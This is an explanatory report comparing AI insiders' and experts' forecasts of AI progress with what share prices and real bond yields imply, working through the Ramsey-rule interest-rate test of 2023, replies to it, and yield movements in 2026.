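# Insider Expectations of AI Progress and the Market Pricing of AI Companies

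## What share prices and expert forecasts measure

People who build artificial intelligence forecast how fast it will improve, and investors trade shares and bonds whose value depends partly on that speed. The forecasts and the prices often seem to disagree. Heads of AI laboratories have spoken of machines matching human intellect within two or three years when bond prices showed little sign of such an upheaval. At other times, the same people have warned that investors pay too much for AI companies.

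Insiders are people who run or work at AI laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Experts are independent researchers and forecasters, whose incentives differ from those of insiders. Market pricing is what the prices of shares, bonds and credit insurance imply about the future, given a stated model. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each forecaster defines it differently. Transformative AI is a broader term for any AI that greatly changes economic growth or living standards, or threatens human survival.

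This report compares the two signals in seven episodes: a test of AI expectations against interest rates in 2023, the movement of bond yields around about thirty AI model releases, the sell-off over the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek in January 2025, the bubble warnings of autumn 2025, the fall in software shares in early 2026, the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026.

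### A price as an average over futures

A share entitles its owner to a slice of a company's future profits. To value it, investors average the profits over the futures they think possible, giving each future a weight equal to its probability. They then mark down money that arrives later, at a yearly rate called the discount rate, which combines the interest on a safe loan with a premium for risk. In symbols,

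price = Σ E[profit in year t] / (1 + r)^t,

where E is the average over futures, r is the discount rate and the sum runs over all coming years. The rate matters a great deal for distant money. A payment of $100 due in 30 years is worth $55 today at a discount rate of 2% and $41 at 3%, so a single percentage point removes a quarter of the value.

A company's share price alone cannot separate how fast investors expect AI to advance from who they expect to profit from it. Suppose a company's market value (the share price multiplied by the number of shares) is $1.4 trillion, and the company is worth $5 trillion if AI advances fast and $0.5 trillion if it does not, both in today's money. If p is the probability of fast progress, then 5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 1.4, and p is 20%. If competition or regulation leaves the company worth only $2 trillion in the fast case, the same market value gives 2p + 0.5(1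 − p) = 1.4, and p is 60%.

The same arithmetic explains how someone can expect faster progress than investors do and still think the shares are overpriced. Suppose someone thinks fast progress is 80% likely, but that competition would limit the company's value to $1.5 trillion if it happens. If the company would otherwise be worth $0.5 trillion, that person would value it at 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = $1.3 trillion, and would sell at $1.4 trillion. This is a weaker claim than calling the market a bubble, which means that hopes of resale or mistaken beliefs hold prices above anything future profits could justify.

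Even when everyone agrees on the payoffs, a price that appears to imply a 20% chance of fast progress may not match what any investor believes, because investors value an extra dollar more in futures where they are poor. If fast progress would cost them their jobs, a share that does well in that future works like insurance, and people pay more for insurance than its expected payout. If a dollar in the fast future is worth twice a dollar in the slow one, the 20% price is consistent with a true belief of about 11%. If fast progress would instead make nearly everyone rich, so that a dollar is worth half as much, the same price is consistent with a belief of about 33%.

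Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, formally models the insurance motive. In the model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter, because the gains go to owners of private AI companies whose shares the household cannot buy. The household can protect itself only partially, by buying listed AI shares. A one percent probability of a singularity then roughly doubles the price of AI shares per dollar of dividend, relative to other shares. This result illustrates how the insurance motive can raise prices, but it is not an estimate of how much of today's AI valuations is insurance. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything after the preface, where he concedes that a proposition other than this pricing result is incorrect as it stands.

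### Which assets should move if AGI were near

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, declared that OpenAI's model Astra had achieved AGI. More capable AI should increase demand for the processors that run it, but Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Shares in CoreWeave, a neocloud (a smaller company, often heavily indebted, that rents out AI computing power), rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead, and that Nvidia had grown so large that traders sell it to raise money for other bets. If Luria is right, the day's prices reflected competition between companies and carried little information about how near AGI was.

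AGI could also hurt Nvidia in the long run. Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. An AI that can do all office work can presumably design chips too, which would leave factories as the scarce asset. But AGI could also raise the value of Nvidia's stakes in other AI companies, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

The laboratories have the most direct claim on the revenue from their models, but competition may erode it. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic could end up like Uber and Lyft, which bring in revenue but not profits like those of Google or Apple. The hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) sell computing power to whichever laboratory wins, but they must first pay for data centres and chips through capital expenditure (capex). If AI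 becomes cheap, they could earn only modest returns on this large investment.

Whether AGI would raise or lower share prices is hardest to predict for employers of office workers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) models today's output as Y = A F(K, L), where A is technology, K is capital and L is labour. With AGI, output becomes Y = A F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that can do anything a worker can. Because firms can always build more of these machines, labour is no longer the scarce input, and scarcity no longer holds wages up. A bank with a large clerical staff would save money, but so would its rivals, and price competition could pass the whole saving to customers. A consultancy or software company could fare worse, because its customers might use AI to produce for themselves what they now buy.

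Economists have used the link between growth and interest rates to test what investors expect from AI, which avoids the question of which company will win. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to the real yield, the yearly return on a bond after inflation, which American investors read from inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS). A conventional bond pays fixed sums, so its price falls when interest rates rise, and holders of existing bonds would lose money if AGI brought a boom. Higher rates would also reduce the present value of every company's distant profits, so good news about AI could in principle lower Nvidia's share price. Fear of catastrophe could instead raise bond prices, if investors sold shares and bought Treasuries and gold.

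Yields also respond to many factors unrelated to AI. When the ten-year US Treasury yield reached 5% in September 2026, GlobalCapital's *If you thought AI was frightening* pointed to heavy government borrowing and oil at $108 a barrel. Korinek expects both AI shares and interest rates to rise as AGI approaches. But he calls financial markets noisy and prone to booms and busts, and he seems right to treat them as only one of four indicators to watch, alongside research breakthroughs, product releases and adoption at work.

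### Efficient markets and the limits of arbitrage

The case for taking share prices seriously rests on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can reliably use that information to beat the market. Investors who know that a share is underpriced will buy it, which raises the price until it is no longer too low. How much the hypothesis implies depends on which information counts as available. Usually this means public information, but a stronger version also includes private information, and AI laboratories hold a good deal of that.

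In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that the models behind the acceleration METR found there were unreleased. Outside investors could not test them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that insiders had been announcing the acceleration for months and that nobody should have needed METR to believe it. Both points can be true, because investors had heard the claim from companies with something to sell, and a careful buyer gives such a claim less weight than the same claim from an auditor.

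Obstacles known as limits of arbitrage also restrict how much a trader can gain from being right. If an investor knows that the company priced at $1.4 trillion in the earlier example has a 60% chance of being worth $5 trillion, the shares are worth $3.2 trillion to her. She still faces a 40% chance of losing 64% of her stake, so she will not commit everything she has. If she runs a $1 billion fund, she can buy less than a thousandth of the company, which hardly shifts the price.

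She can borrow to enlarge the bet, but a temporary fall in the price could then bankrupt her even if her forecast is correct. If she buys $3 of shares for each $1 of her own, and the company's value falls to $1 trillion before the good news arrives, she loses 86% of her capital. Her lender will demand repayment, her clients will leave, and she will have to sell at the low price. Betting that prices are too high is even harder. Investors must sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. If the price doubles before it collapses, they lose as much as they first sold the shares for, and can go bankrupt despite having predicted the collapse.

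Some beliefs about AI offer investors no good trade. The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who foresee an AI catastrophe to bet on it, arguing that signs of doom should move markets before doom arrives. Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse* accepts this for milder dangers, noting that shares in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, had more than doubled in six months, to nearly 200 times its forecast yearly earnings. But protection against extinction is worthless because the seller would not survive to pay. Insurers struggle with lesser AI harms too, because they lack the loss records they normally use to set premiums, and several have asked regulators for permission to exclude such harms from their policies. Investors who doubt that property rights would survive AGI have a similar reason not to trade on their beliefs. Calm prices are therefore weak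 evidence against catastrophe, though they are better evidence about ordinary booms, where the winners expect to be paid and to enjoy the money.

### Where expert forecasts come from

Insiders' views reach the public mainly through their companies' statements. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such statements draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, but they also come from people who want to sell models, recruit staff and influence laws. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has admitted that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and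 the public take the technology more seriously. Insiders' definitions can also shift. In March 2026 Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not return to that benchmark when he declared in September that AGI had been achieved.

Independent inspection corrects for some of this. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can rely on an independent judgement but cannot examine much of the evidence behind it. In remarks reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*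 (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redactions protect commercial secrets and avoid giving rivals a roadmap. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

Surveys ask many researchers the same question, which reduces the influence of any one person's motives. But knowing how to build AI does not make someone good at predicting when it will reach a given level, and the answers become outdated. Korinek notes that in the 2010s the median AI researcher expected AGI in the second half of the century. By 2024 he was quoting an estimate of 5 to 20 years from the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton.

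Forecasting panels try to do better by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting contests). *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even the slowest scenario the panel offered for 2030 described something close to AGI. The question also asked what percentage of panellists would favour each scenario, which differs from the probability that the scenario comes true. After critics pointed out this confusion, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

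Superforecasters are also handicapped here by how far ahead they have to predict. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is an impressive margin, but it is little evidence of skill over 20 years. In prediction markets, forecasters bet money, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes these markets for covering few questions and for having settlement rules that invite gamesmanship.

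Another approach is to model progress explicitly, as the AI Futures Project does. Its early model relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls the weaknesses of that method huge, because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to replacing human programmers and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. The project has since added estimates based on programmers' productivity and on company revenue. Unlike a chief executive's remark, such a model makes its assumptions visible. Todd (2026) judges in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over the past 18 months most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected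 slightly faster progress.

### Forecasts that differ by decades

The forecasts below date from 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's November figures, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the panel's figures.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | Company target of March 2028 |
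| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI researchers so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human ones than do without them | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
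| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, April–May | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. OpenAI's target concerns one occupation, with people still in charge, so someone who expects it on schedule could also expect AGI much later. But definitions don't explain all of the spread. AI Futures gives roughly even odds that all white-collar work will be automated in the next year or so. The institute asked about something close to that, and its median expert gives a 25% chance by 2039. Even that figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100.

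The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives an overall chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median lies somewhere between those years. The question also asks when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, which may be somewhat later than when it is first built.

The panel answered before METR's findings, and forecasts have moved since. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's report was the largest single reason. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large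 as the one they inferred from METR's report. An estimate that one document can move by three years deserves wide error bars in both directions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) puts the 2027 date somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

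Evidence from ordinary work suggests slower progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing. In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimated that the share of research tasks its agents finished on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks lasting two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those lasting four to eight hours. These are large gains for seven months, but the agents still did not finish most of the longer tasks on their own, and the report describes humans as still central to the work.

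### Four readings of a gap

When insiders expect more AI progress than share prices seem to imply, one explanation is that markets are slow to adjust. Investors may lack the insiders' information, distrust it or be unable to trade on it at scale. If so, prices should move towards the insiders' view as evidence accumulates, and early buyers should have done well.

Alternatively, insiders may be biased. They gain from optimism, and people who expect little of AI seldom choose to spend their careers at an AI laboratory. If so, the dates they predict should keep moving later, and they might be more cautious with their own money than in their speeches.

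The two signals may also measure different things. Insiders mostly forecast what AI will be able to do, whereas a share price depends on profits, discount rates, politics and the value of money in each possible future. A 60% belief in fast progress is consistent with a company valued at $1.4 trillion if the company keeps only $2 trillion of the gains.

Finally, insiders and investors may both be wrong. Capable AI could arrive later than insiders say and earn less than investors hope, or it could arrive on time and bring a danger that neither group had allowed for.

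These interpretations can overlap, and a change in share prices rarely shows which is correct. A fall in AI shares could result from slower progress, fiercer competition, higher interest rates or fear of regulation. Distinguishing these causes requires evidence from the same weeks on bond yields, company revenues and what the newest models could do.

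## The interest-rate test of 2023 and the replies to it

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, economists then at Stanford, MIT and Oxford, proposed using bond yields to infer what investors expect from AI. They published the proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about AI risk. They argued that long-term real yields would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether investors thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. In both cases people would have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

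Real yields were low at the time. The 30-year US real yield ended 2022 at 1.6%, after averaging 0.7% over the year. In autumn 2021 the British government had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%.

Chow and his co-authors saw two possible explanations. One was that transformative AI was unlikely for another 30 to 50 years, and forecasters who expected it sooner should reconsider. The other was that bond investors were badly wrong, and anyone who recognised the mistake could make a great deal of money. They leaned towards trusting the market, but described their argument as one model among several that a forecaster should consider.

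### Why abundance and extinction should both raise yields

The argument rests on a standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real yield over some period, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time.

The rule comes from a household's choice between spending a dollar now and lending it for a year. If it lends, it gives up the satisfaction of one more dollar of spending today, written u′(C₀). Next year it receives e^r dollars, each of which brings satisfaction u′(C₁). It marks these down by e^(−ρ) because it is impatient, and by e^(−δ) because it may not be alive to spend them. The household stops adjusting its savings when the two options are equally attractive:

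u′(C₀) = e^(−ρ) × e^(−δ) × e^r × u′(C₁)

Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), so an extra dollar matters less to people who consume a lot. If consumption grows at rate g, an extra dollar next year is worth e^(−γg) times as much as one today. Substituting this into the equation and taking logarithms gives the rule.

Each term adds to the yield that lenders require. Chow and colleagues set impatience at 1% a year. An extinction risk of 1% a year adds another percentage point, because lenders want compensation for the chance that they never spend the money. The effect of growth depends on γ. When a household's consumption doubles, it values an extra dollar half as much if γ = 1 and a quarter as much if γ = 2. With γ = 1 and ordinary growth of 1.8%, the rule gives a real yield of 2.8%. With growth of 30% a year, the three economists' definition of the good version of transformative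 AI, it gives 31%, while real yields in their data had never exceeded 5%.

Uncertainty about growth lowers yields, because people who fear a bad outcome save more as a precaution. The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), therefore subtracts ½γ² times the variance of growth from the yield. If γ is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is ten percentage points, the yield falls by two percentage points. News that made growth both faster and less predictable could therefore leave yields unchanged.

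The rule also applies only to the period a bond covers. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) calls a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within 20 years. But a one-year loan is repaid long before most of the possible arrival dates, so its yield should hardly respond to them. The 30-year real yield of 1.6%, which the paper also cites, is more relevant.

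### Evidence from past growth and shortened lives

Earlier researchers had often found a weak or even negative relationship between growth and real interest rates. Most estimated real rates by subtracting a statistical estimate of inflation from ordinary bond yields. Chow and colleagues instead used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so they didn't need to estimate inflation. For a larger sample, they took ordinary ten-year yields and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters predicted in surveys covering 89 countries. They adjusted both sets of yields for the risk that a government would default.

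Among the inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected yearly growth was associated with a real yield about 0.6 points higher, but in the larger sample the difference was only 0.19 points. These comparisons can mislead because growth and yields both fell in many countries over these decades, and two unrelated declines would look connected. The authors therefore also compared changes over time. When forecasters raised their growth expectations by a percentage point, real yields rose by about half a point on average.

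The estimated effect of expected growth on yields is about half of what Halperin's one-for-one rule of thumb predicts. Even so, growth of 30% instead of 2% would add roughly 15 percentage points to yields, if a relationship estimated from ordinary changes held that far outside the data. The greater weakness is that changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in changes in yields. The evidence supports the direction of the effect, but it is a poor basis for inferring a specific growth forecast from a specific yield. The November 2023 draft also included plans for a test of cause and effect based on patent announcements, but the test was not yet complete.

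They have since updated the paper. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) report in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the 2026 version finds that medium-term real rates rise with both the growth forecasters expect and the growth that follows. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), who study the long decline in real rates, cite the updated paper for the original post's central claim that rapid growth and a threat to human survival would each raise long-term real rates.

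There is much less evidence on extinction, so the paper looks at people whose own life expectancy changed. When a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results fit the theory, and extinction might discourage saving even more than an early death does, since it leaves no heirs to save for. But the results concern large changes in individual life expectancy, and investors might ignore a small yearly risk to everyone. Cold War surveys don't settle the matter, since the 2023 post reported that people who feared nuclear war saved less, whereas the paper describes survey evidence that they saved more.

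### How far a partial belief would move yields

Few investors are certain about AI, but even a partial belief should raise yields. Suppose a bond pays one dollar in 30 years, and investors see a 20% chance that the dollar will be worthless to them by then, because they will be dead or so rich that an extra dollar won't matter. They will pay 20% less for the bond than they otherwise would. Over 30 years, this discount raises the annual yield by −ln(0.8)/30, or about 0.74 percentage points. A 50% chance raises it by about 2.3 points.

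These figures agree well with the more detailed model in the 2023 post. That model used forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of transformative AI at 2% a year until 2030, rising to 4% a year after 2036. It assumed a 15% chance that the technology would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise growth to 30%. The model's 30-year real yield rose from 2.8% to 5.9%, an increase of 3.1 points. Cotra's yearly chances add up to about 63% over 30 years, for which the simple formula gives an increase of 3.3 points. Raising the assumed chance of extinction from zero to 100% moved the model's predicted yield only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

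Nobody could have detected the 0.74-point increase implied by a 20% belief in transformative AI, because the 30-year real yield rose by about two points during 2022 alone. Chow and colleagues attributed that rise mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. The 2023 yields are much better evidence against a belief that transformative AI was nearly certain. In the post's calculation, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would add 13 points to the 30-year yield, but this assumes that the same yearly risk continues afterwards, which makes arrival within 30 years about 98% likely.

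Shorter bonds test short timelines more strictly. A 20% chance that money loses its value within ten years should add 2.2 percentage points to a ten-year yield, and a 50% chance should add 6.9. Since the ten-year real yield was also 1.6% at the end of 2022, investors as a group did not assign a 50% chance to this happening within a decade.

All these calculations assume that money becomes worthless in the AI future. But, as with share prices, an extra dollar could keep some of its value in a boom, or gain value if people lose their wages. If the AI future has probability p, and a dollar there is worth m times what it would be worth in an ordinary future, the 30-year yield changes by −ln(1 − p + pm)/30. The table shows this change in percentage points.

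| Chance of the AI future within 30 years | Money worthless (m = 0) | A dollar worth half as much (m = 0.5) | A dollar worth twice as much (m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.35 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| 20% | +0.74 | +0.35 | −0.61 |
| 50% | +2.31 | +0.96 | −1.35 |
| 80% | +5.36 | +1.70 | −1.96 |

An investor who is 80% sure of transformative AI, but expects a dollar to keep half its value if it arrives, needs only 1.7 percentage points of extra yield. Risks with opposite effects on yields can also cancel out. A 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a future where a dollar is worth twice as much leave the yield unchanged, even though investors see a 20% chance of upheaval.

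Inferring a probability from a yield also requires knowing what the yield would be without AI, and economists disagree about that by more than a percentage point. The model in the 2023 post predicts 2.8% when the chance of transformative AI is zero, which was already well above the actual yield of 1.6%. Rachel (2025) puts the natural rate, meaning the real rate that keeps the economy in balance, at between 0 and 1.2% if no new force such as AI disturbs it. A 30-year real yield of 2.75%, roughly its level in March 2026, implies no chance that AI will make money worthless if the baseline is 2.8%, but a 37% chance if the baseline is 1.2%. The 37% figure is too high because lenders also want a premium for tying up their money for 30 years, which Rachel's natural rate leaves out, but the size of that premium is uncertain, which makes the inference even harder.

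### Whether a believer could profit

Anyone who believes that yields are too low can short government bonds and profit if their prices fall. Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in the Treasury market alone. They calculated that a fund holding long inflation-linked Treasuries would lose 60% of its value if real yields rose by three points. That calculation uses an approximation that works best for small changes in yields. A bond that pays everything in 20 years would fall by 45%, which would still give a short seller a large profit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he was betting against 30-year government bonds. The argument is that if such an obvious bet existed and professional investors declined it, they probably did not believe in short timelines.

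Traders who expected transformative AI soon might still have declined to short bonds. Suppose an asset paid $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. If its owner will be dead or extremely rich by then, nobody will want to hold it on the last day, so nobody will buy it the day before, and so on back to the present. Shorting bonds helps only if yields rise while money still matters, which requires many other people to change their minds first. Wealthy believers could instead save less and spend more, but even billionaires cannot spend enough to affect the world's supply of savings. On this view, long-term yields mostly reflect the plans of tens of millions of ordinary savers, and the best-informed traders have little influence.

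The 2023 post anticipates part of this objection, replying that a trader misses out only if AI takes off too suddenly for the market to react. Progress since then has come in public steps, and forecasters have repeatedly revised their dates in response, so traders have had opportunities to do the same. The post also points out that a believer can gain without waiting for the market to agree. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at zero interest expects to repay only $5 on average. The post suggests that people with short timelines borrow to fund AI safety work. However, lenders limit how much any one person can borrow, so this too would hardly move yields.

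The objection is most persuasive for sudden extinction or sudden abundance, where traders would have little time to collect or enjoy their winnings. It matters less for a gradual boom, in which yields could rise in stages and traders could spend what they earned. But yields should rise least in a gradual boom that leaves money with much of its value. Stable yields are therefore weaker evidence than the 2023 post suggests, because informed traders may stay out of the market in the sudden cases and the expected rise is smaller in the gradual case.

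### Abundance that leaves money valuable

In another reply, Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), questions whether growth makes people value future money less. He points out that growth means better goods as well as more of them. Television sets, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI makes future products far more desirable at the same price, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later than it does now, and people will want to save more. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 20 years, for instance, has a strong reason to save for it. Yields could therefore fall as AGI approached.

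Chow and colleagues had already conceded much of this in their academic version. They accept that a steady supply of new goods could keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. They also accept that if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that raises all incomes equally gives them no reason to save less. In either case, expecting abundance would not change real yields, but expecting extinction would still raise them.

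Past growth offers a partial test of these exceptions. It also brought new goods, such as television and modern medicine, and people cared about status then too. Yields still tended to rise with expected growth, though by less than the usual calibration implies, possibly because new goods and status preserve some of the value of extra money. Decker's reply is a good reason to expect yields to respond less to AI, but the historical record gives little support for expecting no response.

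### Two models of who will own the AI

The Ramsey rule treats the whole economy as a single household. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has written two models that drop this simplification in different ways and give opposite results.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), the earlier of the two, models an economy in which transformative AI replaces all human workers, and the wages they earned go to whoever controls the machines. A household's share of that income depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer controls 10% more AI labour. Every household therefore has a reason to consume less and build up capital beforehand, but because they all do so, nobody's share increases.

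The rush to save raises interest rates because a household's share of AI labour depends on the capital it owns, and loans to others don't count. Lenders therefore demand a high rate to make up for the share they give up. Meanwhile, the extra investment lowers the return on machines and buildings, so the return on capital and the interest rate on bonds diverge.

Using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, Maresca finds a one-year real interest rate of 16.3%. Using Cotra's forecasts, he finds 9.9%. Both rates fall to 3.1% when wealth has no influence on who controls the AI. The 30-year rate is about 12% with either set of forecasts, compared with 5.7% and 7.2% when there is no race.

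If people behaved like this, low yields would be even stronger evidence that they don't expect transformative AI. But households in Maresca's model save around 80% of output, which he calls extreme. The model also assumes that every household shares the forecasters' beliefs, and he acknowledges that the average household probably does not. The 10–16% range is best understood as an estimate of what would happen if such beliefs spread to everyone and nothing restrained the resulting competition for wealth.

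Maresca's 2026 paper changes the assumption about who can invest. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. With the calibration in the 2023 post, the Ramsey rule would predict a safe rate of about 12% at that level of growth. The equity premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect shares to earn over safe bonds, rises from 6% to more than 20%. In a passage quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, Maresca explains that people who live on their wages and cannot invest in risky assets save desperately to protect their future purchasing power. They can buy only safe bonds, so they bid up bond prices and push yields down. He says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

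Chow and colleagues considered inequality in 2023 and thought it mattered less. They argued that people with more money have more influence on prices, so if a wealthy minority expected to become far richer, its reluctance to save would still push yields up. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. Maresca's 2026 model assumes growth of only 11%, and at that rate it is easier to imagine many workers losing out.

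The disagreement is about whose savings set the price of safe bonds. The 2026 model seems to understate workers' investment options, since many Americans can buy listed shares through a pension or brokerage account. But they could not buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic on the stock market for most of this period, and people who fear losing their jobs may not want to hold risky assets. A milder version of the effect therefore seems plausible, and it would be enough to offset the modest increases in interest rates that partial beliefs imply.

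Other economists have proposed further reasons why yields might fall on good news about AI. The gains might go to rich households that save most of their income. AI might also improve the US government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Howard Kung and James Paron help develop this second explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They are trying to explain why Treasury yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models, which the Ramsey rule would not predict.

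These mechanisms all concern futures in which people survive and want money, so they leave the effect of extinction risk unchanged. But they undermine the claim that any kind of transformative AI must raise yields. Low yields are still good evidence that investors do not expect a broadly shared boom or human extinction in the near future, but poor evidence about whether they expect highly capable AI whose gains go mostly to its owners.

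### Real yields in 2026

Halperin still defends the test, though he now states its limits more clearly. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded on 31 March 2026, he put the 30-year real yield at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years. He considered this within the normal historical range and far below what investors would demand if they shared the expectations common in San Francisco. He attributed most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and thought that borrowing for data centres was probably adding to it. He thinks yields rule out 30% growth in the near future, but that it would be hard to tell from them whether investors expected 5% growth. He considers a boom like that of the late 1990s plausible in the next few years, and a much larger acceleration possible in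 the long run.

The yield had risen by about 1.15 percentage points since the end of 2022. If AI caused the whole rise, investors' estimate of the chance that money becomes worthless within 30 years would have gone from zero to 29%. A long-term inflation-linked bond would have lost roughly a fifth of its price in that time, so the bet that Chow and colleagues described would have made money before costs. But inflation and central banks can explain much of the rise, so it does not show that people with short timelines were right.

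Yields on ordinary bonds rose further after the summer, and the ten-year Treasury yield reached 5% in September. That figure includes expected inflation. If investors expected prices to rise by 2.5 to 3% a year, the real yield was between 2 and 2.5%. This was higher than in early 2023 but well below what a 50% chance of transformative AI within a decade would require.

Several explanations for the increase do not require investors to expect an AI boom, including the government borrowing and expensive oil that GlobalCapital pointed to. Silicon Continent's *r without g* explains that debt can raise real yields without any increase in growth, because a government that needs to sell more bonds has to accept a lower price for them. Monetary policy may also have contributed. In late July, according to Blockworks, the Federal Reserve left its interest rate unchanged although inflation was far above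 its 2% target. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to lower prices eventually but data-centre spending to raise them over the coming year. Investors who doubt that inflation will fall on its own would demand higher nominal yields and might also expect the central bank to raise real rates later.

Christensen and Rudebusch note that Stephen Miran argued, as a Federal Reserve governor, that higher tariffs and other fiscal changes were putting strong downward pressure on the natural rate. The net effect of government policy on yields is therefore in dispute, which makes it even harder to work out how much of their movement AI could explain.

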